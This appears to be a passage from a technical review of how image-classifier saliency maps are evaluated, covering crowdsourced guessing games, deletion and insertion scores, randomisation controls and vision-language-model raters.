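Counting a worker as correct from the first success onwards also assumes that extra pixels never make an image harder to recognise. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, found that the equivalent assumption fails for text. They recruited 800 workers to identify the category of film reviews and news items from the 5 to 40 words that an explanation method ranked highest. Each worker saw each text only once, so measured accuracy could fall as the number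 of words rose.

The researchers used the term "Flip" for a text that workers classified correctly from a few words but incorrectly from more. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, was the best of the seven methods they tested, but it produced flips in 28 of 100 film reviews. Workers classified one negative review correctly from 5 and from 10 words, but not from 20, 30 or 40. Some flips were probably noise, because randomly chosen words produced 42 flips and each result was a vote among only five workers.

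Lu and colleagues expect flips to be rare in images, because someone who has recognised a cat is unlikely to stop recognising it when more of it is visible. They mention two exceptions, a picture that contains both a cat and a dog, and a set of pixels that happens to trace an animal's shape. This seems plausible, but the earlier image experiment couldn't have tested it, because workers stopped as soon as they were right.

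Exposure rate is also a crude measure of how much a viewer sees. A solid patch of 2,500 pixels counts the same as 2,500 scattered dots, although the patch shows texture and the dots mostly don't. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, proposed a related curve. They start with a blurred image, sharpen the regions that a saliency map ranks highest, and plot a classifier's accuracy against the image's information content, estimated from its compressed file size. Scattered sharp pixels compress poorly, so using this measure in a game with people would probably widen the gap between patchy and scattered maps.

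### Results for the four methods

Grad-CAM had the largest area on both sets of images, and every method did better than random pixels:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Plain gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food101** | 0.639 | 0.469 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.334 |
| **Animal95** | 0.752 | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.608 | 0.354 |

If we read the area as one minus the average exposure rate, workers needed to see about 36% of the pixels to recognise a food with the Grad-CAM ranking and about 67% with the random one.

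Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation was 0.170 for food but 0.056 for animals. Lu and colleagues suggest that animals are easier to recognise in general, but the random baseline hardly improved from food to animals. Guided backpropagation gained 0.227, twice as much as Grad-CAM, probably because it traces edges, and a giraffe is easier to identify by its outline than a curry is.

Lu and colleagues then recalculated the areas using fewer judgements, to see how many workers such a study needs. The smallest version averaged 0.3 workers per combination of image and method, so most combinations had none. For food, this left about 90 judgements per method, but the order of the five rankings was the same as with ten workers. For animals, SmoothGrad and plain gradients changed places in the smallest version, with areas of 0.624 and 0.622.

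Lu and colleagues say the ranking doesn't depend on the number of workers. This holds for Grad-CAM's lead but is slightly too strong for third and fourth place. They give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell whether the final difference of 0.016 between SmoothGrad and plain gradients on animals is real. The workers varied a lot in how much of an image they needed, particularly for food, where Lu and colleagues suspect cultural differences. They assigned the combinations at random, so this variation adds noise but shouldn't favour any method.

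These results suggest that a researcher with a fixed budget is better off having one or two workers judge each of many images than having ten judge each of a few. Adding workers averages out differences between people but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of images.

### Why Grad-CAM came first

Lu and colleagues found Grad-CAM's lead somewhat surprising, because guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad trace objects more accurately when the saliency maps are viewed on their own. But workers in the game see only the pixels of the photograph that the map selects, not the map itself. Because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse (7 by 7 for ResNet-50), its highest-ranked pixels form connected patches, while the other methods tend to select scattered pixels, which convey less to a person.

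This explanation is convincing, but it implies that much of Grad-CAM's advantage could come from the shape of its maps rather than from which regions they highlight. A blob placed without any knowledge of the classifier would also show a connected piece of the photograph. A random map on Grad-CAM's own grid could test this, but the random baseline can't because it scatters single pixels.

Another experiment shows how much shape can matter. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of every image in a collection of bird photographs and trained a network on what was left. The network reached 71.0% accuracy when they deleted random pixels, but 28.2% when they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither kind of mask contains any information about a model. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to the guessing game, where people guess and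 the important pixels are shown instead of deleted, but the results suggest that the game needs a control for shape.

In a more recent game, all the competing methods highlight connected regions, and Grad-CAM's lead is much smaller. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) tested a new method that assigns importance to whole shapes in the image. Its 43 participants identified objects in 150 ImageNet photographs. They saw a masked image beside its heatmap and chose from four classes and "Not sure". Each image had only one reveal, and every method uncovered as much of the image as MorphoSHAP's most important shape covered, so no method could gain by showing more.

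Participants were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP also assign importance to regions. With roughly 240 trials per method, the 2-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP is too small to show which is better.

After each guess, participants saw the full photograph, its label and the heatmaps from all the methods, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6% and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, so the method whose pixels were easiest to recognise was much less popular than MorphoSHAP.

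Lu and colleagues also point out that Grad-CAM's lead fits earlier checks, in which some gradient-based maps barely changed after researchers randomised a network's weights. The game can't confirm this, because the classifier plays no part in the guessing.

### Comparing the crowd with automatic schemes

Human judgements take time and money to collect, so Lu and colleagues checked whether automatic schemes would have ranked the methods the same way. They used four schemes. Two keep the pixels that a map ranks highest, and two remove them. In each pair, one scheme uses the original classifier and the other trains a new one on altered images. All four produce an accuracy-exposure curve. A large area under the curve is good for the schemes that keep the highest-ranked pixels, and a small area is good for those that remove them.

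The table gives the areas for Food101, followed by the Spearman correlation between each scheme's ranking and the crowd's on both sets of images, calculated from the published ranks:

| Scheme | Better area | Grad-CAM | Guided backprop. | SmoothGrad | Gradients | Random | Correlation, Food101 | Correlation, Animal95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and evaluate | Larger | 0.669 | 0.340 | 0.265 | 0.316 | 0.136 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
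| Keep and retrain | Larger | 0.667 | 0.494 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.340 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Remove and retrain | Smaller | 0.211 | 0.140 | 0.258 | 0.346 | 0.366 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Remove and evaluate | Smaller | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.3 |

For example, the crowd ranked the five columns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on Food101, while keep-and-evaluate ranked them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Two of the ranks differ by one, so the sum of the squared differences is 2 and

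$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.9$$

Remove-and-evaluate ranked them 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, which gives a correlation of 0.

Grad-CAM came last under remove-and-evaluate, where deleting the pixels it ranked highest harmed the classifier less than deleting pixels at random. The shape of its maps is again a likely explanation. Deleting a connected patch leaves the rest of the photograph intact, and the classifier may recognise the food from that. Deleting scattered pixels fills the whole image with holes, unlike anything in the training data. Lu and colleagues compare the effect to adding white noise, which can fool a classifier. The connected patches that help Grad-CAM when its pixels are shown would therefore count against it when they are removed.

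Keep-and-evaluate is the same game with the classifier as the guesser. It shows the classifier the highest-ranked pixels at each exposure rate and plots the accuracy of its labels, so it's not surprising that the results often agree with the crowd's. The classifier seems to depend even more on connected patches than people do. On Food101, the area under its accuracy curve was slightly larger than the crowd's for Grad-CAM (0.669 against 0.639) but much smaller for random pixels (0.136 against 0.334). The levels aren't directly comparable, since workers chose from a short list and could try again after a mistake, but the contrast between the two kinds of map is large.

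Lu and colleagues conclude that keep-and-evaluate is the closest of the four schemes to human judgement, partly because its agreement with the crowd persisted across exposure rates. The areas alone don't establish this. With only five items to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so 0.9 and 0.8 are hardly different. The random baseline also inflates the agreement, because nearly every scheme puts it last. Without it, keep-and-evaluate has a correlation of 0.8 with the crowd on both sets of images, and a random ordering of four methods would do at least that well one time in six. The correlations for remove-and-evaluate become −0.2 and −0.4.

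Lu and colleagues describe remove-and-retrain as altering the training images and testing on intact ones. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the scheme, and its version alters both, so that the new network is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. If Lu and colleagues ran the scheme as they describe it, their figures don't show how well the original version agrees with people.

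A smaller study casts more doubt on using a classifier in place of human guessers. Biessmann and Refiano (2021) ran a very similar game in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*. Sixty-two crowd workers judged whether a face was happy or angry as the share of visible pixels rose from 5% to 60% in ten steps. The study compared guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and plain gradients. Workers were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients, the same order that Lu and colleagues found for those two methods. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible and disappeared above 45%, when almost everyone could recognise the expression.

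Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same masked images to the emotion classifier. Its accuracy did not clearly rank the explanation methods, and at some exposure rates it was highest with plain gradients, the method that had worked worst for people. The study used only ten photographs, and each worker saw all of them with every method, so remembering a face may have helped in later rounds. Because the order was random, this would have made the methods look more alike in the human results without favouring any of them.

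The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Biessmann and Refiano didn't include Grad-CAM, which did far better than the other methods with both kinds of guesser in the larger study because its maps show connected patches. With Grad-CAM and the random baseline also left out of the larger study, the crowd's guesses and the classifier's rank the remaining three methods differently on both food and animals. A classifier can apparently replace human guessers when the maps differ as much as a solid patch and scattered dots, but not for choosing between methods whose maps look alike.

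## Designing a guessing game and interpreting its score

A guessing game's score depends on its rules as well as on the saliency maps. Some rules let players succeed by luck, and others let them succeed without learning anything about the model.

### How players answer

In a multiple-choice game, some of the correct answers are lucky. If a guesser recognises the object in a fraction $p$ of rounds and otherwise picks one of $k$ labels at random, the observed accuracy $a$ and the true recognition rate are related by

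$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{k}, \qquad p = \frac{ka-1}{k-1}$$

An accuracy of 70% with four labels therefore means that the guesser recognised the object in 60% of rounds. This correction is rough, because people can also rule labels out. Someone who sees a patch of fur can eliminate "curry" and "guitar" without identifying the animal. Lu and colleagues chose their wrong labels at random, which makes them easy to rule out. Wrong labels that resemble the right one are better, because the guesser then needs to see the parts that distinguish them.

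Players who type their answers are unlikely to be right by luck, and their wrong answers are informative. *Eye into AI* (Morrison, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a player who saw four regions of a photograph of broccoli and typed "lettuce" and "spinach". The regions evidently conveyed a green vegetable but not which one. However, someone has to decide whether "puppy" counts as "dog", ideally without knowing which explanation method was used in the round.

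If players can answer again after each reveal, they get more chances to guess correctly by luck. With five labels, a player who guesses at random and never repeats an answer is right by the $j$th attempt with probability $j/5$, so the accuracy-exposure curve would rise even if the extra pixels showed nothing. Showing each player an image at only one exposure rate avoids this but requires more rounds. With 100 images, four methods, five exposure rates and five people for each combination, it takes 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 if each person sees all five exposure rates in turn. A compromise is to keep the successive reveals but allow only one answer, so the player decides when to commit. In either design, nobody should see the same photograph with two different methods, because they may remember it.

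### What players see

Revealing single pixels follows the saliency map's ranking most closely, but it favours methods whose top pixels are connected. Revealing whole regions is fairer to methods with scattered maps, although the choice of regions then affects the score. Human marks can also produce scattered reveals. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) uncovered images in the order given by overlapping human marks, as in ClickMe, starting where the marks were densest. Where a person had drawn a line, the density depended on how fast the mouse had moved, so the reveal could start in several small clusters. A human order is still useful in a game because it shows how well a good revealer can do.

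Designers also have to choose what players see in the hidden area. Peekaboom left it blank. In *X-ToM* (2019), players saw a blurred photograph with sharp "bubbles" and had to say, for example, whether a person was running or walking. Blur suits a question about a detail, because the player already knows the general scene. If the question is what the picture shows, players can sometimes answer from the blurred background alone, which raises every method's score and narrows the differences between methods. Researchers can measure how much the background helps by including rounds in which nothing is revealed.

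Points and time limits discourage players from waiting until the whole image is visible, but they also make the score depend on typing speed. If a new region appears every ten seconds, a player who recognises the object after eight seconds but types slowly will appear to have needed the next region. Recording the time of the first keystroke would separate recognition time from typing time.

The last choice is whether to count the true label or the model's predicted label as correct. The two differ only when the model is wrong, and many games leave those images out.

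### Eye into AI

Morrison and colleagues built a game in which each player takes both roles. They tested it on the image classifier GoogLeNet, using 39 photographs that the model had classified correctly. Each photograph showed a single object from one of seven categories, such as fruits or instruments. They used the game to compare LIME, Grad-CAM and feature visualisation. Feature visualisation generates synthetic pictures that strongly activate particular units in the network, and it doesn't reveal any of the photograph.

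Fifty people recruited online played the game three times, once with each method. In the explainer round, the player saw a photograph, its class, and the method's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked pieces of explanation in random order. The player chose the four that would best help someone else guess the class.

The player then had two rounds as a guesser, one with the method's top-ranked pieces and one with a random baseline. A new piece appeared every ten seconds, up to four, and players could type as many guesses as they liked without penalty. They scored more points if they needed fewer pieces. Players who were still stuck got a hint about the category and then four labels to choose from. The top-scoring half of players earned a $1 bonus on top of their $1.60 fee.

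For LIME and Grad-CAM, each piece uncovered about 10% of the pixels, so neither could gain by showing more. LIME's baseline revealed random superpixels. Grad-CAM's baseline used the saliency map of a different photograph, so a map made for a bell pepper might determine which parts of a parrot were visible. The baseline for feature visualisation was a random selection of the synthetic pictures.

After one piece, 54% of players guessed correctly with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME, compared with 8% and 6% for their baselines. Lu and colleagues' experiment left open whether Grad-CAM did well only because its maps form connected patches. The Grad-CAM result shows that the location of the patches clearly matters, since maps borrowed from other photographs have the same patchy shape but rarely helped players.

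Grad-CAM's lead over LIME is less certain. Morrison and colleagues report it as significant after correction ($p = 0.03$), but the lead is only 27 successes to 18. Comparing the two counts directly, treating the rounds as independent, gives $p \approx 0.07$. After four pieces the lead was no longer significant, and neither was LIME's advantage over Grad-CAM's borrowed maps. By then about 40% of the photograph was visible, so many objects were probably easy to recognise regardless of the order in which the pieces appeared. The methods Biessmann and Refiano compared also became indistinguishable at about that point.

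Feature visualisation was much harder. Ten of the 50 players guessed correctly after up to four pictures, and one did with the baseline. One player complained that the pictures for "strawberry" looked like colourful paintings of animals. Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference from the baseline ($p = 0.09$), but the same people played both rounds, so a paired test is more appropriate. An exact McNemar test gives a $p$-value of at most about 0.01. The synthetic pictures apparently conveyed a little information.

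In the explainer rounds, 86% of the pieces that players chose were top-ranked when Grad-CAM did the ranking, compared with 68.5% for LIME, 59% for feature visualisation and 50% expected from random choices. This is a coarse test of agreement because players only had to tell a method's top-ranked pieces from its bottom-ranked ones. In a photograph of one object, that often means telling the object from the background.

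Of the players, 70% said they would like to keep playing, and most didn't consider themselves knowledgeable about AI. That matters for collecting data on a large scale. The experiment was small, with 50 rounds for each condition spread over 39 photographs, so a few easy or difficult images could have shifted the results.

### ExAG, a game about when to trust the model

In Eye into AI, the model finishes its work before the game begins. *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents ExAG, a game in which the player has to deal with the model's mistakes during play. A visual question answering model has a secret image, and the player must find it among several similar ones by asking the model questions. The player might ask how many people there are, and the model answers "5". If the model has miscounted, the image showing five people is the wrong one. An explanation can help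 by showing what the model probably counted.

Ray and colleagues first let about 60 people, in six teams, decide whether to give up extra points to see explanations. Players won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations and 28% of the 49 in which they didn't. This comparison is weak because players used explanations in 61.2% of games in the first half of play and 91.3% in the second. About 40 of the 49 games without explanations therefore came from the first half, when players had less practice.

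The second experiment was better controlled. In it, 69 online workers played 1,469 games, choosing among five images in each. Workers assigned to see explanations alternated between blocks of five games with and without them. Some explanations were attention maps, which highlighted the regions and objects that the model weighted most heavily. Others were text, which listed five related questions and the model's answers to them. A player who sees the model contradict itself has a reason to distrust its original answer.

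| Explanation | Games won with it | Games won without it, same group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.7% | 64.9% | 1.8 points |
| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% | 6.9 points |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% | 5.8 points |
| All three groups together | 69.3% | 64.3% | 5.0 points |

Ray and colleagues report larger gains, including 8.1 points overall. Their baseline was the first five games of all the workers, including a group that never saw explanations and won less often from the start. The within-group differences in the table are a fairer measure. Attention maps, the explanations closest to saliency maps, made no significant difference by themselves on either comparison.

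Other workers rated how well each explanation fitted the image, the question and the answer. Explanations rated as wrong lowered the win rate, but those rated as correct didn't generally raise it. When most of the model's answers were wrong, players did better in games with at least one explanation rated as good ($p = 0.013$). But good explanations tended to accompany correct answers, so those games may also have contained better answers. The ratings also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

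### A segmenter would win

A program that outlines objects would probably beat most explanation methods in the revealer's role, although it has no connection to the classifier. For a photograph of a boat, it would reveal the hull and the mast, and nearly everyone would type "boat".

The formula for the score makes the problem plain. If $m_i$ is the mask that reveals part of image $x_i$, $g$ is the guesser's answer and $y_i$ is the correct label, the accuracy over $N$ rounds is

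$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g(x_i \odot m_i) = y_i\,\right]$$

The classifier doesn't appear in it. It can affect the score only through the masks, and only if the explanation method actually uses it.

A random baseline doesn't expose this, because the segmenter would beat random regions by a wide margin. The maps that Morrison and colleagues borrowed from other photographs don't expose it either, because they show only that a method responds to the photograph, which a segmenter also does. When a classifier relies on water, the game even scores a wrong map above an accurate one, because the accurate map would reveal the water, the guesser would type "lake", and the method would lose the round.

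Morrison and colleagues answer this kind of criticism by arguing that explanations need human evaluation because "only people can determine if an explanation makes sense for people". They also say that player understanding is the only ground truth available. The first point is right, and automatic tests of faithfulness can't replace human evaluation. A map could describe the network perfectly and still be useless because people can't make sense of it, and the results for feature visualisation suggest that this happens easily.

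The reply supports only the claim that people can make sense of a picture, not that the picture gives them information about the model. Morrison and colleagues define a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". But they included only images that GoogLeNet had classified correctly and told players to guess the original image, so a player could succeed by recognising the object without thinking about the network. They acknowledge this and recommend that future versions include misclassified images and ask players which class the AI predicted.

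### Controls that bring the model back in

The first control replaces the trained model with a copy whose weights are random. Researchers compute maps for the same images and the same classes from both networks and have different people play with each set. The quantity of interest is the difference

$$\Delta = A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{randomised}}$$

$\Delta$ is zero for a segmenter, apart from noise, because the segmenter produces the same masks whatever the network's weights are. A method with high accuracy but a $\Delta$ near zero finds objects without using what the network learned. Neither Eye into AI nor Lu and colleagues' game included this control. A large $\Delta$ shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and the maps could still misrepresent the evidence the network uses.

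The second control uses images that the model misclassifies and asks whether guessers name the model's wrong answer. Take a photograph of a dog with a ball that the network labels "ball":

| What the guesser sees | Likely answer | Scored by the true label | Scored by the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog, outlined by a segmenter | "Dog" | Hit | Miss |
| The ball, highlighted by a map for the predicted class | "Ball" | Miss | Hit |
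| A random piece of lawn | "Grass" | Miss | Miss |

If the model misclassifies a proportion $e$ of the images, a guesser who always names the true object agrees with the model in $1-e$ of the rounds. That is 100% in Eye into AI, where $e$ was zero, and 50% in a game with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

This control can miss segmenters that accept a word as a prompt, as many modern ones do. Given the network's answer, "ball", such a program will outline the ball and win the round without any information about why the network chose that label. It would still fail the first control if the prompts stay the same, so the two controls work best together. Errors between similar classes are a separate problem. When a network mistakes a kuvasz for an English setter, no part of the photograph shows a setter, and most people couldn't name either breed.

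*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a small study that shows how to separate the two ways of scoring. The researchers adapted it from HIVE, a 2022 framework for testing whether people can use visual explanations. Thirty-three people saw a photograph of a bird with four explanations, each showing the evidence for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. Random picks would be right 25% of the time. The researchers recorded how often people picked the true species and how often they picked the model's answer.

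IsoPartFormer, the researchers' own classifier, scores parts of the bird separately. With its explanations, people picked the true species in 43 of 99 trials (43.4%) and the model's answer in 51 (51.5%). The two counts can differ only when the model was wrong, so on those images people picked the model's wrong answer eight more times than they picked the true species. The explanations therefore carried some information about what the model would answer, even though that information misled people about the bird. Participants may have chosen whichever explanation showed the strongest evidence, but that is a reasonable way to predict a model's answer.

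People picked the true species in 40.4% of trials with Grad-CAM and 39.4% with ProtoViT, which compares parts of the image with learned examples. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate with IsoPartFormer.

Another design uses photographs that contain at least two objects. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps and answered the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" Participants can't answer just by recognising what is in the photograph, because it contains more than one object. A segmenter that always outlines the largest object would fail about half the time if the target were chosen at random, but one prompted with the target class would succeed.

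### Measuring what people can do with the maps

A more direct approach is to ask people to predict the model's behaviour. In its second phase, *X-ToM* shows players new, unblurred images to test whether the explanations from the first phase helped them understand the system. Besides the task in which people choose among several predictions, HIVE has one in which they judge whether a prediction is correct. Tomczyk and colleagues' results for the judging task show why correct and incorrect predictions need separate scores. With PDiscoFormer, another classifier that explains its decisions through parts, people accepted 77.6% of the correct predictions but rejected only 24.0% of the incorrect ones. They said "correct" about three quarters of the time, whether or not the prediction was right. Grad-CAM had the highest average of the two rates, 64.6%, against 53.4% for IsoPartFormer, so the best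 method in this task was not the best in the other.

Earlier studies found that automatic scores are poor guides to this kind of performance. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) summarises three of them. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) and the HIVE study found that localisation scores did not indicate how well people could use the maps to judge a model's predictions. Colin and colleagues (2022) found no association between faithfulness scores and how well people could predict a classifier's output. In their experiments, Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for one of three classifiers.

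Kares and colleagues then ran their own comparison of Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation with 166 participants, most of whom had degrees in information technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of images in that class a ResNet-50 network classifies correctly. They also predicted which of six further photographs the network would classify correctly. Each participant saw maps from only one method.

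Estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Participants got 37%, 39% and 40% of their predictions about individual photographs wrong, respectively. These differences are small, though Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was significant on both measures. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped. Participants could have based their answers on how difficult the photographs looked. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods, so they wouldn't have revealed the differences in performance.

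The automatic scores favoured guided backpropagation, which did best on four of the seven, including energy share, where it scored 0.44 against 0.41 for LIME and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. People did best with Grad-CAM, despite its having the lowest energy share. Within the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation groups, however, people made better estimates for classes whose maps had a higher energy share, with an error about 1.4 to 1.8 points smaller for each increase of 0.1. Kares and colleagues suggest that localisation may be the most useful stand-in for human performance. That is possible, but the association rests on only 12 classes, and their analysis probably overstates its statistical significance because it allowed for differences between participants but not between classes.

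In all these experiments, nobody knows exactly how faithful each map is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) solves this by simulating the AI. Participants learn to predict its labels for time-series plots with highlighted segments. Depending on the group, the highlights overlap the segment that determines the label by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, so the researchers can relate people's performance to a known level of correctness. The same design would work with images.

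### Replacing the people with a program

Human players are slow and expensive, and a vision-language model could in principle replace them as the guesser. Published work seems to use these models mainly as raters. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) had two of them rate Grad-CAM maps from 0 to 5, based on photographs masked with the maps. On 200 photographs, the models' ratings had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the average ratings of the paper's own authors, compared with 0.35 for the best of three automatic scores based on altering the image. The ratings measured whether the map was on the right object, which a segmenter's map always would be.

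Experiments with text suggest that a model used as the guesser could score well without any information about the classifier. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%. Given only a task description and the class names, language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations added little, possibly because the language models were mostly solving the task themselves.

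Hiding the class names behind codes such as "Class_1" created another problem. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that only named the predicted class, and it scored higher than every real method because it revealed to the language model which code stood for which class. In an image game, a segmenter prompted with the predicted class would have much the same effect, so the comparison should include one. Poché and colleagues also recommend over-sampling the classifier's errors and using several language models.

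*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PASTA, which predicts people's ratings of explanations instead of their guesses. The researchers collected about 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods on 1,000 images. Only 24 people supplied them, roughly 26,000 ratings each, so the data reflect a narrow group's tastes in great detail. Raters answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class and whether it was easy to understand. A network then learned to predict the ratings from the photograph with its heatmap, using features from a vision-language model.

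The best version's predictions for images and methods that were not in the training data had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.50 on the first of those questions and 0.25 on the second. A single rater's correlations with the most common rating were 0.84 and 0.72, though these are somewhat inflated because the most common rating includes that rater's own answer. The predictions can show broad preferences but are a poor substitute for asking people about a particular map.

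Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the predicted rating to change the explanations. RISE normally weights each random mask by the classifier's score for the class. They replaced that weight with

$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{class}}$$

where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted human rating and $S_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's score. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary RISE, and at $\lambda = 1$ the classifier's score no longer affects the weights. In one of their two examples, a photograph of a building, moving from 0 to 1 raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. In the other, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness barely changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that maps made with $\lambda = 1$ neglect the model's true behaviour, and they observed that such maps could highlight spurious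 regions while leaving out others.

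## Testing whether the model uses the highlighted region

Human outlines and guessing games can show that a map finds the object, but not that the model relies on the highlighted region. Researchers test this by altering the image or the model and recording what changes, which requires no human reference. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that highlights every region that substantially affects the model's output and no others.

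### The boat and the water

Suppose a classifier's score for "boat" is 0.1, plus 0.4 if the boat is visible, plus 0.5 if the water is visible:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4\,b + 0.5\,w$$

Here $b$ is 1 when the boat is visible and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is defined the same way for the water, so the full photograph scores 1.0. One explanation method highlights exactly the boat, and another highlights exactly the water.

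The boat map fits the human box perfectly, and removing the region it highlights lowers the score by 0.4. The water map misses the box, but removing its region lowers the score by 0.5. The boat map therefore does better on localisation accuracy but worse on the removal test. Neither map meets the strict standard, because each leaves out a region that matters about as much as the one it highlights.

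### Deletion and insertion

Most saliency maps rank pixels instead of marking a single region, so Petsiuk and colleagues proposed removing pixels gradually. For the deletion score, they replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, a few at a time, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Here the probability should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

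If the boat, the water and the sky each fill a third of the photograph, the areas are as follows, with straight lines joining the points:

| Ranking in the map | Score during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, boat, sky | 1.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Boat, water, sky | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Sky, boat, water | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

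The size of the regions can reverse this order. If the boat fills 10% of the photograph and the water 50%, deleting the boat first gives an area of 0.295 and deleting the water first gives 0.445. Deleting the boat first gives the smaller area because the boat contributes more to the score per pixel, even though the water contributes more in total.

Sharp maps also do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes. The paper argues for deletion because its early steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from it. Tomczyk and colleagues report a similar split on 200 bird photographs. Of the nine methods they tested, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score but the sixth-best insertion score, and B-cos came second on deletion and last on insertion. Several of these methods explain different classifiers, so the differences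 in score don't come from the maps alone.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the insertion and deletion tests by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It also uses the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class.

In Petsiuk and colleagues' own comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, RISE beat Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677). RISE masks the image and records the model's score, which is close to what the test does. Rawal and colleagues object to this kind of overlap. They show that for a broad family of scores based on altered inputs, one can build an explanation method that fits those same inputs and gets the best possible score.

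They also examined the problem on tabular data, using classifiers that relied on a protected attribute such as race but had been modified to fool LIME or SHAP. Two scores based on altering inputs failed to rate the correct explanation higher in 10 of 20 checks. The modifications apparently fooled the scores as well as the explanation methods.

### When the cues interact

So far the boat and the water have contributed independently. Suppose instead that the classifier counts the water only when the boat is in view, so that $f = 0.1 + 0.4b + 0.5bw$. Or suppose that either cue is enough for the full score. The table gives the fall in score at each removal:

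| How the cues combine | Boat removed, then water | Water removed, then boat |
|---|---|---|
| They add up independently | 0.4, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.4 |
| Water counts only with the boat | 0.9, then 0 | 0.5, then 0.4 |
| Either one is enough | 0, then 0.9 | 0, then 0.9 |

In the second row, the water is worth 0.5 if it is removed before the boat and nothing if it is removed after. Both numbers are correct. KernelSHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives 0.65 for the boat and 0.25 for the water. This is a reasonable way to divide the score, but the averages don't show that the water does nothing by itself.

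In the third row, removing one region has no effect, so a test that stops there would reject both maps even though the classifier uses both cues. A deletion curve continues until the second cue is also gone. With three equal regions, a map that ranks the boat first and the water second has a deletion area of 0.55, against 0.85 for a map that ranks the sky second. Both maps have an insertion area of 0.85, because the classifier's score reaches its maximum as soon as the boat appears. Both areas are worth reporting because, when cues are redundant, the insertion area can't show whether a map highlights all of them.

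### What replaces the missing pixels

Researchers cannot remove pixels from a photograph without replacing them, because the classifier needs a value at every position. The replacement can also affect the classifier's prediction. For example, the classifier may still respond to a patch of water as water if researchers paint it blue, or mistake it for a road if they paint it grey.

Petsiuk and colleagues filled the missing pixels differently for their insertion and deletion scores. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. Blur worked badly for deletion because a good classifier can often work out what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings, so they replaced deleted pixels with a constant value.

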